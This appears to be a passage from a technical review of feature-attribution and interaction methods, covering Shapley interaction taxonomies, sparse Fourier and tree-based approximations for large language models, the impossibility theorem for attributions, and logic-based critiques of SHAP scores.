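The two models have the same interaction and the same attribution for x₁, but x₁ is unnecessary in the first because x₂ already provides the same effect, and useless in the second because x₂ blocks it. Someone who wants to raise the second score should change x₂, while the first model's inputs need no change.

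Oh's taxonomy separates such cases with three quantities. The standalone effect is what the feature adds to background cases, which is +0.25 for x₁ in both models. The in-context effect is what it adds when all the other features have their actual values, which is 0 in both. The third quantity is what the other features add without it, which is +0.25 in the first model and −0.25 in the second. If the other features make up for at least half of the effect that the feature loses in context, its label is "redundant"; otherwise it is "gated". The remaining labels are "inactive", "standalone", "amplified" and "reversed".

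Oh tested the labels on fitted models whose underlying formulas were known. A rule that used only the first-order value of x₁ and its interaction with x₂ never identified a redundant or gated feature, because it could not tell them apart. The taxonomy was right in 74 percent of redundant cases and 76 percent of gated ones. Applying the same labels to second-order n-Shapley values worked about as well when the rule also used the other features' attributions. A rule that was given the partner feature and used the sign of the partner's first-order value had an overall accuracy of 91 to 94 percent, compared with 86 to 88 percent for Oh's method. This sign helps because the two values of x₂ in the table above have opposite signs. An interaction value alone is therefore not enough to tell redundant and gated features apart, but a full set of Shapley quantities already contains the missing information,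 as Oh acknowledges.

The sign of an interaction also has to be compared with the signs of the features' main effects. In a random forest that predicts house prices, Dhamdhere and colleagues found that most of the strongly interacting pairs of features were substitutes, probably because the features were correlated. For houses priced below average, the main effects were negative, so the positive interactions meant that the features were redundant.

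In Oh's medical insurance example, a random forest predicted charges in dollars. Smoking had the largest effect, most of it standalone. On average, its interaction with other features added $7,198 for seven smokers with a body mass index of 30 or more and subtracted $8,804 for smokers below 30. A single attribution for smoking would have combined the standalone and interaction effects. However, the labels depend on a threshold for the smallest effect that counts. Their agreement with the true formulas was about 95 percent at Oh's default threshold but only 60 to 70 percent at a much lower one. Oh did not test whether the labels help people make decisions.

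The features in an interaction can get unequal shares of it. Under the small-step split of *Aumann-SHAP*, their shares can even have opposite signs.

In one comparison of two heart patients, cholesterol, maximum heart rate and an electrocardiogram measure had a three-way interaction of 0.0103 in the model's predicted risk. An equal split gives each feature 0.0034, while the stepwise method gives cholesterol −0.0044 and the other two 0.0069 and 0.0077. The paper calls the positive share for cholesterol a sign error that could misdirect treatment, but this overstates the problem. The entire three-way interaction vanishes if cholesterol stays at its reference value, so in one clear sense cholesterol contributes to it. The negative share describes what happens at values between the two patients, and the whole interaction is about one percentage point of risk.

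The evidence that the stepwise split is correct has a similar weakness. On a synthetic formula, *Aumann-SHAP* converges to the "ground truth" while the equal split does not, but that ground truth is the straight-line integral that the method approximates by design. On credit data, the two rules ranked the features differently in 17 of 138 cases. The values of v(S) don't determine which ranking is better, because both rules start from the same dividends. The choice depends on whether a feature's intermediate values mean anything. They might for a loan applicant's debt, which can be paid off gradually, but not for whether the applicant has a checking account.

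## Can interactions be found in large models?

A prompt of 1,000 tokens contains 499,500 pairs of tokens and about 166 million triples. Calculating a Shapley-based interaction index exactly requires a score for each of the 2^1,000 subsets of tokens, a number with 302 digits. Even with 50 tokens, a model that scored a thousand masked prompts per second would need about 36,000 years. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) checks its estimates against exact values, but enumerates all subsets only for up to 25 features, and 25 features require 33.6 million scores.

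Restricting the search to pairs still leaves too many model calls, because the indices average each pair's double difference over different sets of other tokens. Measuring each pair only once, with the rest of the prompt in place, would take about half a million calls for 1,000 tokens, and it wouldn't measure interactions among three or more tokens.

### How a stand-in saves model calls

Recent methods assume that interactions are sparse, meaning that all but a few are close to zero. A modest sample of subsets may then be enough to find the large ones. The methods have four steps in common:

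1. Choose several thousand subsets of the tokens and replace all other tokens with a placeholder.
2. Run the model on each masked prompt and record the score.
3. Fit a simpler function, the stand-in, that predicts the score from the list of tokens present.
4. Calculate the interactions from the stand-in, which requires no further model calls.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use a sum of Fourier terms as the stand-in, with one coefficient F(T) for each set of tokens T:

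f(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| × F(T).

Each set T adds its coefficient F(T) to the score if an even number of its members are present and subtracts it if the number is odd. In the lakeside example, in thousands of dollars, the coefficients are 342.5 for the empty set, −37.5 for the plot, −12.5 for the boathouse and 7.5 for the pair. With both features present, the score is 342.5 − (−37.5) − (−12.5) + 7.5 = 400. Multiplying the pair's coefficient by 4 gives the usual interaction of 30, and similar formulas give the Shapley value and the other indices.

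Fourier coefficients are less sensitive to noise than dividends are. The dividend of five tokens is computed by adding and subtracting 32 scores, so independent errors in the scores grow almost sixfold. A Fourier coefficient is an average over masked prompts, and averaging reduces these errors. Kang and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm based on dividends failed in practice for this reason.

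SPEX uses techniques from error-correcting codes to find the large coefficients without trying every set. It arranges the masks so that the coefficients fall into 256 groups, and measures only the sum of each group. If few coefficients are large, many groups contain just one of them. SPEX then repeats the measurement after switching some tokens between present and masked. This reverses the sign of F(T) whenever an odd number of T's members are switched. After several repeats with different tokens switched, the pattern of signs shows which tokens belong to T. SPEX subtracts F(T) from the other sums that include it, which can reveal more large coefficients.

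With the main settings, SPEX needs 39,168 model calls for an input of 467 to 973 tokens and 43,008 for one of 974 to 1,992. The number grows slowly with length, but SPEX saves no model calls on short inputs. For 8 to 11 words, the same formula gives 16,128 masks, although at most 2,048 different ones exist.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of model calls by using gradient-boosted trees, a sum of many decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The method masks tokens at random, fits the trees, converts them into Fourier terms and keeps the largest terms. About 200 terms were enough to match the fit of the full set on film reviews and image captions.

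Trees suit this task if large interactions build on smaller ones, because a tree can first split on one word and then on a second word within that branch. Butler and colleagues tested whether interactions build this way on 20 inputs from each of two tasks. They took the largest Fourier terms, removed one token at a time from each term's set of tokens, and found that over 80 percent of the smaller sets were also among the largest terms. ProxySPEX matched the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth of the model calls. It reduced total computing time by less, about threefold for film reviews and fivefold for captions.

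Thies and colleagues also fit boosted trees, in a method called ProxySHAP, but skip the Fourier conversion. Each leaf applies only when certain features are present and certain others absent, so its contribution to an interaction index has a simple formula. Adding up these contributions gives the exact index for the stand-in. The time per interaction grows in proportion to the size of the trees, whereas the Fourier conversion takes, in the worst case, four times as long for each extra level of depth.

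If the stand-in fits the model badly, even an exact index for the stand-in is wrong for the model. ProxySHAP can correct for this by estimating the interactions in the remaining errors and adding them to the stand-in's. But the variance of this correction grows with n^(k−1) for interactions among up to k of n features. With 1,000 tokens, keeping the variance low would take far more than 1,000 model calls for pairs and far more than a million for triples. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features.

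ProxySHAP was tested on 54 datasets of tables, text, images and graphs. Its squared error was lower than that of ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ where exact values were available, often by orders of magnitude, and it remained usable with more than 1,000 features. Many of the tabular models were boosted trees, which could favour ProxySHAP because it uses trees to approximate the model, but the advantage also held for other kinds of model. Beyond 25 features, exact values were available only for special cases such as tree models, graph networks and artificial functions, so the benchmark can't measure how accurate the estimates are for a language model with a long prompt.

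### Are interactions few and small?

For large language models, researchers usually check the stand-in's predictions on new masked prompts. They measure accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average score, and negative for worse ones. Kang and colleagues used 10,000 random masks per input. On short inputs, they also compared stand-ins that allow only single features with ones that allow pairs, triples or sets of four.

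| Input | Single features | Up to pairs | Up to triples | Up to sets of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

The film reviews support the assumption that interactions involve few features, since pairs of words explain most of the variation that single words don't. HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, supports it less, since even sets of four sentences leave 16 percent of the variation unexplained.

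For film reviews of 32 to 63 words, a stand-in model that included interactions between pairs of words was still feasible and had an R² of 0.90. For inputs of 64 or more words or sentences, Kang and colleagues could compare SPEX only with methods that ignore interactions, such as LIME. DROP is a set of questions that require counting, adding or sorting facts in a paragraph.

| Input | LIME | SPEX | Fourier terms found by SPEX |
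|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 32–63 words | 0.67 | 0.93 | 150 |
| Film reviews, 512–1,013 words | 0.61 | 0.73 | 86 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | 0.71 | 82 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.43 | 0.48 | 57 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | 0.63 | 73 |

SHAP had a negative R² in all five rows, but Shapley values are designed to add up to the full score, not to predict the scores of masked inputs. LIME is therefore the fairer comparison. Interactions improve the fit over LIME in every row, though only slightly for DROP.

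The last column is weaker evidence for sparsity than it seems, because the number of terms falls as the input gets longer and the fit gets worse. A model is unlikely to use fewer combinations in a 1,500-word review than in a 50-word one, so SPEX probably misses many small effects in long texts. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail without sparsity, and these results don't show whether the unexplained part consists of many weak interactions or a few that SPEX did not find.

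Other evidence comes from inputs with few enough features to score every subset. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, report 50 to 150 interactions per prompt. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also finds, on 20 inputs, that most interactions are close to zero, and gives sufficient conditions for sparsity. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, nearly reproduce a model's scores on all masked inputs with the largest 3 to 5 percent of interactions. Their example question has 13 words that can interact, which gives 16,384 possible interactions, so 3 percent is still about 490.

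The number of interactions also depends on how one writes them. The table counts the terms, excluding the constant, that describe three simple rules for ten tokens.

| The score is 1 if | Nonzero dividends | Nonzero Fourier terms |
|---|---|---|
| all ten are present | 1 | 1,023 |
| at least one is present | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| an odd number are present | 1,023 | 1 |

Lou et al. and Qin et al. add "OR interactions", which take effect when at least one member of a set is present. These reduce the second rule to a single term. Both papers split the score into an AND part and an OR part, and choose the split that makes the interactions sparse. This shortens explanations, but some of the sparsity then comes from the method.

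The same caution applies to the finding that large interactions contain smaller ones. If a score is 1 only when three words are all present, each pair of those words has a dividend of zero but a Fourier term as large as the triple's. The 80 percent figure is a good reason to use trees, but it doesn't show that the smaller combinations have any effect of their own. When Butler and colleagues built an artificial function from ten random sets of five features, without the smaller sets inside them, the trees fitted it poorly.

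### What a good fit does and does not establish

A high R² on new masks shows that the stand-in predicts the model's scores on prompts masked in the same way. SPEX and ProxySPEX keep each token with probability of about one half, so almost every masked version of a 1,000-token prompt contains between 450 and 550 tokens. The full prompt, whose score the user wants to explain, contains all 1,000, far outside this range.

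Suppose one word raises the score by 1, and a ten-word phrase raises it by another 1 only if all ten words are present, so the complete prompt scores 2. If random masks keep each word with probability one half, the full phrase appears in only 1 of every 1,024 masks on average. A stand-in model with no term for the phrase therefore has an R² of 0.996 on these masks, yet it predicts a score of about 1 for the complete prompt instead of 2.

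ProxySHAP reduces this risk by sampling all subset sizes equally often, so about a tenth of the masks keep at least 90 percent of the tokens. Another safeguard is to start from the complete input and mask the features that are most influential according to the stand-in. In such tests, masking the features selected by ProxySPEX changed the output over 20 percent more than masking those selected by methods without interactions. These tests provide better evidence than R² about the complete prompt, although they test the choice of features and not the size of each interaction.

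An exact fit on all masks does not show that interactions capture a model's internal logic, because 2ⁿ dividends can reproduce any list of 2ⁿ scores, including random numbers. Qin and colleagues nevertheless treat this fit as a theoretical guarantee. The empirical finding that a few interactions come close to reproducing the scores is informative, because a few interactions could not closely reproduce a random list.

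### Masking is a choice of reference

A method that masks a token must replace it with something, and the replacement defines what the token's absence means. Kang and colleagues replace masked words with the token reserved for unknown words, and blur the masked regions of images. Lou and colleagues replace a word's numerical representation with a baseline vector that is supposed to carry no information. Deleting the word would move its neighbours together and might leave a grammatical sentence with a different meaning. Each choice gives a different value function, so it can change the interactions, just as a different baseline does in a model of house prices.

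The choice of how to remove words may matter little for some purposes. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) compares deleting words, substituting tokens and blocking the model's attention to them in CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption. Its measure of how well the method recognises interactions changed by at most 0.05. This is reassuring for CLIP's short captions, but it may not hold for language models given long prompts, where replacing half the words produces a much stranger input.

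### What researchers have found with interactions

In an early study of language models, *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024) examined whether interactions follow grammar. They used GPT-2, which predicts the next token, and BERT, which fills in missing ones, on Wikipedia text cut to 50 tokens, and replaced tokens with padding. To approximate the Shapley-Taylor index, they calculated one double difference for each pair of tokens and divided its size by the size of the full output, which discards the sign.

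In both BERT and GPT-2, interactions were weaker when the two tokens were further apart or further from the predicted token. Among tokens the same distance apart, those more closely connected in the sentence's grammar interacted more strongly, and this pattern was clearer in BERT. Tokens within fixed expressions, such as "break a leg", also interacted more than average in BERT. In GPT-2 this held mainly when the tokens were further apart and further from the prediction. These are correlations in two small, old models, but they show that the measured interactions are related to known features of language.

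For long inputs, the clearest example comes from HotpotQA, where human annotators marked the sentences needed for each answer. In one input of 128 sentences, which has 341,376 possible triples, the strongest three-way interaction that SPEX found was between exactly the three marked sentences. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotations are a flat list of sentences, while SPEX returns logical combinations of them. A match therefore confirms that the model used the right sentences, but not how it combined them.

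Kang and colleagues also investigated why GPT-4o mini fails a modified trolley problem. The trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever, but the model rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1 percent of the time. SPEX found a negative interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". They suggest that the model associates this combination with the original puzzle. This is plausible, but they did not test it by rewording those four words.

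They did make one such change for a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, which answered correctly only 11.8 percent of the time. SPEX gave negative values to many words in a sentence warning that pulling the lever could cause physical strain, even though the warning is another reason not to pull it. Removing the sentence raised accuracy to 20.8 percent. This supports what SPEX found about the sentence, though mostly about its individual words rather than their interactions.

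Kang and colleagues divided a photograph into 48 patches and asked the vision-language model LLaVA-NeXT what the photograph showed. The model answered, "A dog playing with a basketball." Patches of the dog and patches of the ball had positive interactions, so together they made this answer more likely than their separate effects would suggest. Different parts of the dog had negative interactions, which the researchers interpret as redundancy. However, the example is a single image, and Oh showed for tabular models that a negative interaction alone does not prove redundancy.

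Thies and colleagues explained how CLIP matched 200 images with their captions, using between 1,000 and 100,000 model calls for each pair. Each pair had 60 to 72 patches and tokens, too many to compute exact interactions, so they tested each explanation by adding and removing inputs in the order it suggested and measuring the effect on CLIP's score. ProxySHAP gave better results for its computing time than ProxySPEX and an earlier regression method. Correcting the errors of ProxySHAP's stand-in model took about ten times as long and did not improve the results.

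The same methods can study parts of a model instead of its inputs. Butler and colleagues switched off random subsets of the 96 attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 5,000 subsets, they recorded the model's accuracy on 120 history questions. They used the stand-in to decide which heads to keep. On the remaining 111 questions, the reduced model was more accurate than one chosen with a lasso, which ignores interactions. Interactions also accounted for more of the variation in the last layers than in the first. The experiment covers only one model and one subject, but it is unusually convincing because the interactions led to a better choice of heads, as tested on new questions.

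Lou and colleagues compared pairs of models, drawn from fifteen open ones, on the same prompts. They counted an interaction as shared if both models had it with the same sign. Shared interactions tended to involve fewer tokens and mostly raised the score of the predicted token. Interactions that were not shared largely cancelled out, and Lou and colleagues regard them as similar to noise. But cancellation is weak evidence for this. In the college admissions example, the dividends of 1, 1 and −2 for the woman who applied to physics also cancel, and each reflects a real part of the rule.

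The results of Qin and colleagues are a stronger reason for caution. They made trivial changes to the format of multiple-choice questions, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". In one example, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" only fell from 0.62 to 0.61, but the one among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. When the model's answer changed, about half of the large interactions reversed sign. Even when the answer stayed the same, most of these interactions either reversed sign or changed in size by more than a factor of two.

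Across 50 open models, interactions among many words were the least stable. Larger models and those fine-tuned to follow instructions were more stable, mainly in interactions among few words. Qin and colleagues attribute the instability to the models' unreliable reasoning. Some of it may come from arithmetic, because the dividend of four words combines 16 scores and small shifts in each can add up. Either way, anyone who finds a four-word interaction in one prompt should check whether it persists when the format changes before treating it as a property of the model.

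## What can attributions show about what a model computes?

An applicant who learns that income contributed −40 points to a credit score could draw at least four conclusions, each of which needs its own evidence: that a different income would change the score, that income accounts for 40 of the points between this score and the average, that the model uses income, or that the model follows some particular rule for income.

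| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The score would change if this feature changed | The gradient for very small changes, a new run of the model for larger ones | The other features stay fixed |
| This feature accounts for part of the gap from the reference | Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and other complete methods | The reader knows the score, the reference, the value function and the rule for splitting interactions |
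| The model uses this feature | Two inputs that differ only in this feature and have different scores, or a nonzero marginal Shapley value | The calculation is exact; a value of zero does not prove the opposite |
| The model computes this function | The model's formula, or its scores for all inputs that matter | Attributions for one prediction are enough only if the reader already knows the form of the model |

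In a linear model, one attribution can support all four. The house's age had an attribution of +20,000 dollars because the house was 20 years younger than average. Dividing 20,000 by −20 gives −1,000 dollars per year, which is the coefficient. This works only because the model is linear, and most people use attributions on models that aren't.

### High attributions at the top of a curve

The model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)² has one feature, so there are no interactions to complicate the attribution. With a standard normal background, its average score is 0, so every complete method must give x an attribution equal to the score.

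| x | Attribution (= score) | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| −0.41 | 0 | +2.83 |
| 0 | +1 | +2 |
| 1 | +2 | 0 |
| 2 | +1 | −2 |
| 2.41 | 0 | −2.83 |

At x = 1 the attribution is at its maximum of +2, yet raising x to 1.5 lowers the score to 1.75. The inputs 0 and 2 have the same attribution, but raising x increases the score at 0 and decreases it at 2. At 2.41 the attribution is zero, although the slope is steeper than at 2. All five attributions correctly describe the gap from the average, but they don't show which direction x should move.

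### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turn this observation into a general result. They consider a user choosing between two descriptions of how the score depends on a feature near a given input, for example "rising" and "falling". The user may apply any rule, including a randomized one, to the attributions for that input. The rule's specificity is the probability that it picks the first description when the first is true, and its sensitivity is the probability that it picks the second when the second is true. Both are worst cases over all models that fit the true description.

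The theorem states that specificity and sensitivity can add up to at most 1. Tossing a coin without looking at the model already achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The result rests on three assumptions:

- The attribution method is complete and "linear". Linear here means that if a model adds up one function per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both qualify.
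- The feature can take values outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about, and the reference includes some of those values.
- The possible models include functions that follow either description near the input and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks with ReLUs can represent such functions.

A small example illustrates the idea of the proof. An applicant earns 50,000 dollars and wants to know what a change of up to 10,000 would do. The baseline income is 30,000. Two models use only income, and each connects its points below with straight lines.

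| Income (thousands) | 30 (baseline) | 40 | 50 (applicant) | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score in model A | 450 | 490 | 500 | 510 |
| Score in model B | 450 | 510 | 500 | 490 |

Income has an attribution of 500 − 450 = +50 in both models, but a raise helps in A and hurts in B. Any rule that uses only the attribution must treat the two models alike. If it predicts "rising" with probability 0.8, it is right about A 80 percent of the time and about B 20 percent of the time. The same construction works for any pair of behaviours between 40 and 60, because the baseline score can be changed without changing the scores in that range. Conversely, giving model A a baseline score of 520 would change its attribution to −20 without changing how a raise affects the applicant's score.

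All complete and linear methods agree on models like A and B, so Sarpong and Commey misread the theorem when they cite it as proof that disagreement between methods is unavoidable. The problem is what a reader can infer from the number these methods agree on.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often people would go wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate an average over simple models of the form axⁿ − x, with a random. For n = 2, an input of x = 1, and a reference with mean 0 and variance 0.75, the slope at the input is 2a − 1 and the attribution is 0.25a − 1. Their signs differ when a lies between 0.5 and 4, which happens in 31 percent of models if a has a standard normal distribution.

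They state that the error rate always exceeds 25 percent when the average of xⁿ over the reference is between 0.5 and 1. This is true only under a further condition, such as the reference having mean zero. A single baseline of 0.8 also meets their stated condition, but the signs then differ in only about 2 percent of models. An attribution behaves more like a slope as the reference gets closer to the input.

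### Experiments on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues then tested real networks, ten for each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 test cases per network, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range. One task was to predict from the attribution whether raising the feature would give a higher output than lowering it. The other was to identify the features that the output was unusually sensitive to. In almost every case, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method beat guessing by much on images.

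The results for the first task are weaker evidence than they look. The test counted a large positive attribution as a prediction that raising the feature would help. That rule fails even in a linear model if the reference is the average, as the age of the house shows. It works in a linear model if every baseline value is the lowest in the data, since no feature can then be below its reference. Integrated Gradients did generally perform better with the lowest values as its baseline than with the averages. So the experiment shows that reading the sign of an attribution as advice, as people do, is unreliable, but not that someone who also took the reference into account would have done as badly.

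### What the theorem leaves possible

The theorem does not invalidate attributions read as shares of the gap, because income does account for the 50 points between the baseline and the applicant in both models. It also does not invalidate gradients as a guide to small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for small enough changes, the gradient always distinguishes a feature that affects the score from one that has almost no effect.

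For larger changes, one can run the model again. One run at an income of 60,000 gives a score of 510 in model A and 490 in model B, which answers the applicant's question. Comparing the attributions at both incomes would also answer it, since they rise from +50 to +60 in A and fall from +50 to +40 in B, but computing them requires the scores that already answer the question.

Checking a whole range takes more runs. Suppose the user wants to know whether the output is zero throughout a range of width δ or reaches at least ε somewhere in it, and the slope never exceeds L. If the output reaches ε at some point away from the edges, it must be nonzero for a distance of ε/L on either side. A random query lands on this stretch with probability 2ε/(Lδ), so n queries find it with probability

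1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With ε = 0.1, L = 1 and δ = 1, ten queries succeed 89 percent of the time and twenty succeed 99 percent. A feature with no effect never produces a false positive.

The number of model runs needed rises steeply when several features may have to change together. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that roughly 20,000 runs would detect an effect with over 90 percent probability. The same calculation gives about 200 million runs for twenty pixels. They present this brute-force search as a method with a guarantee, and leave finding more efficient methods with guarantees as an open problem.

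### Features that cannot affect a decision

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) makes a separate criticism, based on logic. It considers sets of features that, if held at their present values, guarantee the same classification whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set that has no unnecessary members, and irrelevant otherwise. Changing an irrelevant feature is never necessary to change the class, even in combination with others.

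In one of their examples, a bank approves employed applicants with a high salary and unemployed applicants with high savings. All eight combinations of employment, salary and savings are equally common. The output is 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, so the average output is 0.5.

| Applicant | Employed | Salary | Savings | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employed, low salary, high savings: rejected | −0.25 | −0.375 | +0.125 | −0.5 |
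| Employed, high salary, high savings: approved | 0 | +0.375 | +0.125 | +0.5 |

Savings are irrelevant for the rejected applicant but have a Shapley value of +0.125. The bank ignores the savings of employed people, so being employed with a low salary guarantees rejection. For the approved applicant, employment is relevant because being employed with a high salary guarantees approval, but employment has a Shapley value of zero.

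*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs cases in which an irrelevant feature has the largest Shapley value. For example, a monitor might report a fault (1) if the power is on and exactly one of three sensors is silent. When the power is on and all three sensors are working, the output is 0. The three working sensors guarantee this output whether the power is on or off, so the power is irrelevant. Yet its Shapley value averages contributions that depend on how many sensors' states are already fixed in the calculation.

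| Sensors known to work | Expected output, power unknown | Expected output, power on | Added by the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average of the last column is 11/64, or +0.17. Each sensor gets −0.12. By absolute size, the irrelevant feature ranks first.

Huang and Marques-Silva found their first examples by searching through functions with up to four features. Their second paper proves that such functions exist for any number of features above about three, with some restrictions to odd or even numbers, but this does not make them typical. For four features, the larger of the paper's lower bounds guarantees about 250 such functions out of 65,536, and the guaranteed fraction shrinks rapidly as features are added. Huang and Marques-Silva describe the bounds as loose, so the true fraction could be much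 higher. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) constructs further classifiers with the same defects.

### Does the numbering of classes matter?

Averaging a classifier's output requires coding its classes as numbers, and the choice of numbers is often arbitrary. With two classes, this choice does not affect the counterexamples above. For example, recoding 0 and 1 as 5 and 9 multiplies every Shapley value by 4, so zeros stay zero and the ranking by size stays the same.

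With three or more classes, how the classes are numbered can determine the result. Suppose a travel app predicts that someone will cycle if it is dry, with or without luggage. If it rains, the app predicts that they will take the bus without luggage and drive with it. The prediction to explain is "car", and the baseline is no rain and no luggage.

| Numbering | Rain | Luggage |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle 0, bus 1, car 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
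| Bus 0, bicycle 1, car 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Car 1, everything else 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Rain is three times as important as luggage under one numbering but has no importance under another. The last row avoids the problem by recording only whether the prediction is "car". This is a sound choice for any classifier that outputs labels, but it would not help the bank's applicants because their two classes already have this form.

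### Repairing the value function

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) keeps the Shapley formula and changes the value function. It requires that a feature's score be zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant, that renumbering the classes leave the scores unchanged, and that the method also work for classes without numbers. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) repeats these requirements as the basis for "corrected SHAP scores".

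One value function that meets them gives a set of features the value 1 if the set guarantees the prediction and 0 if it does not. The rejected applicant's employment and salary then get 1/2 each, and savings get 0. For the approved applicant, salary gets 2/3, while employment and savings get 1/6 each. In the fault monitor, the three sensors get 1/3 each and the power gets 0.

These numbers divide up a guarantee, whereas ordinary Shapley values divide up a gap from the average, so they have no sign and are not in the unit of the model's output. They also suit models that predict classes better than models that predict amounts, because guaranteeing an exact house price, for example, would usually require fixing every feature the model uses. Huang and Marques-Silva argue that no efficient algorithm for computing them is likely to exist, even for some restricted kinds of classifier whose ordinary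 Shapley values are easy to calculate.

A corrected score of zero can also mislead. The power switch scores zero because it plays no part in guaranteeing the current output, but the monitor still uses it. If one sensor were silent, turning the power off would change the output from 1 to 0.

The counterexamples show that a feature with a large Shapley value isn't necessarily a reason for the model's decision. This matters to rejected applicants, who want reasons. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) goes too far in concluding that nobody should trust Shapley values for explanations if they can put features in the wrong order. Knowing that the power is on doubles the expected output from 3/16 to 3/8, and the feature's positive value correctly shows that it pushed the output towards a fault.

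### Tests with known answers

We could settle such disputes by testing if we knew the correct attributions in advance. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) attempt this in *XAI-Units* with small networks that they wired by hand, each with one known behaviour. They also trained ordinary networks on the same data. The table shows the mean squared error of several methods on two of the tests.

| Method | Interaction, hand-wired | Interaction, trained | Cancellation, hand-wired | Cancellation, trained |
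|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.084 | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| Gradient times input | 0.000 | 0.124 | 0.175 | 0.108 |
| Shapley values by sampling | 0.073 | 0.074 | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.128 | 0.131 | 0.470 | 0.574 |
| LIME (linear) | 0.099 | 0.104 | 0.179 | 0.253 |

In the interaction test, a yes-or-no feature c determines the weight of a number x. For example, if the score is x when c = 0 and 3x when c = 1, then it is 6 at x = 2 and c = 1. The benchmark treats 6 for x and 0 for c as the correct answer, because it switches c on first and adds x afterwards. The Shapley values are 4 for x and 2 for c, which counts as an error. Shapley values score worse because the benchmark divides the joint effect by a different rule, and more computation would not bring their error to zero.

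The cancellation test, in which c can cancel the effect of x, uses the opposite rule and adds x before c. If the score is x when c = 0 and 0 when c = 1, the correct attributions under this rule at x = 2 and c = 1 are +2 and −2. But this is also an interaction in which the weight of x falls from 1 to 0, and the interaction test's rule would give 0 and 0. The Shapley value, +1 and −1, is halfway between the two "correct" answers.

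The perfect score of Integrated Gradients on the hand-wired interaction also depends on how the network behaves between c = 0 and c = 1. The network apparently switches to the second weight almost as soon as c leaves zero, at values of c that never occur in the data. If the weight of x instead rose steadily as c went from 0 to 1, Integrated Gradients too would give 4 and 2. In trained networks, Integrated Gradients and sampled Shapley values have similar average errors, and the variation between the five trials is nearly as large as the errors.

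The benchmark is more convincing where the answer does not depend on how to split a joint effect. KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling estimate the same quantity, so the gap between 0.470 and 0.055 in the cancellation test points to poor approximation. Another test uses features that add the same amount to every logit and so cannot affect the probabilities. Captum's implementation of DeepLIFT failed this test badly. Lee and colleagues traced the failure to a normalisation step that the software package applied to probabilities instead of logits. When the step was applied to logits, the error fell to zero.

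They also trained a small language model to give a fixed reply whenever a rare word appears in the prompt. Removing one token at a time put all the attribution on that word. Shapley sampling put 67 percent there, LIME 37 percent and Integrated Gradients 4 percent. In a version trained less aggressively on the word, every method put less than 8 percent there. Removing single tokens has an advantage when one word controls the output, but it would do worse if either of two words were enough to trigger the reply.

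*Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) argues that any unit test of an explanation method must be a user study, because explanations are supposed to give people accurate beliefs about a system. This requirement is too strict for the normalisation error, which could be found without a user study. But a correctly computed attribution of +2 for the quadratic model would pass every technical test and still lead many readers to raise x.

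### How people read the numbers

Sarpong and Commey list misreadings of attributions that they say have appeared in published applied papers. One is that increasing a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution. For the house, this would make an extra square metre worth 60,000 dollars instead of 3,000. Another is that a feature with a larger attribution matters more for the underlying phenomenon, which confuses the model with the world.

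Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 medical study in which Liu and colleagues used Shapley values to examine which patients cancer trials should admit. The features were the trials' eligibility criteria, and the score was the hazard ratio, which compares the rates of death in two treatment groups. Liu and colleagues wrote that criteria with values near zero "had no effect on the hazard ratio". The impossibility theorem does not strictly cover this case, because it assumes features with more than a few possible values, and a criterion is either in force or not. But a value near zero still does not establish that a criterion had no effect, because effects can cancel out. In the college admissions example, gender had a value of zero for a woman whom the college rejected because of her gender.

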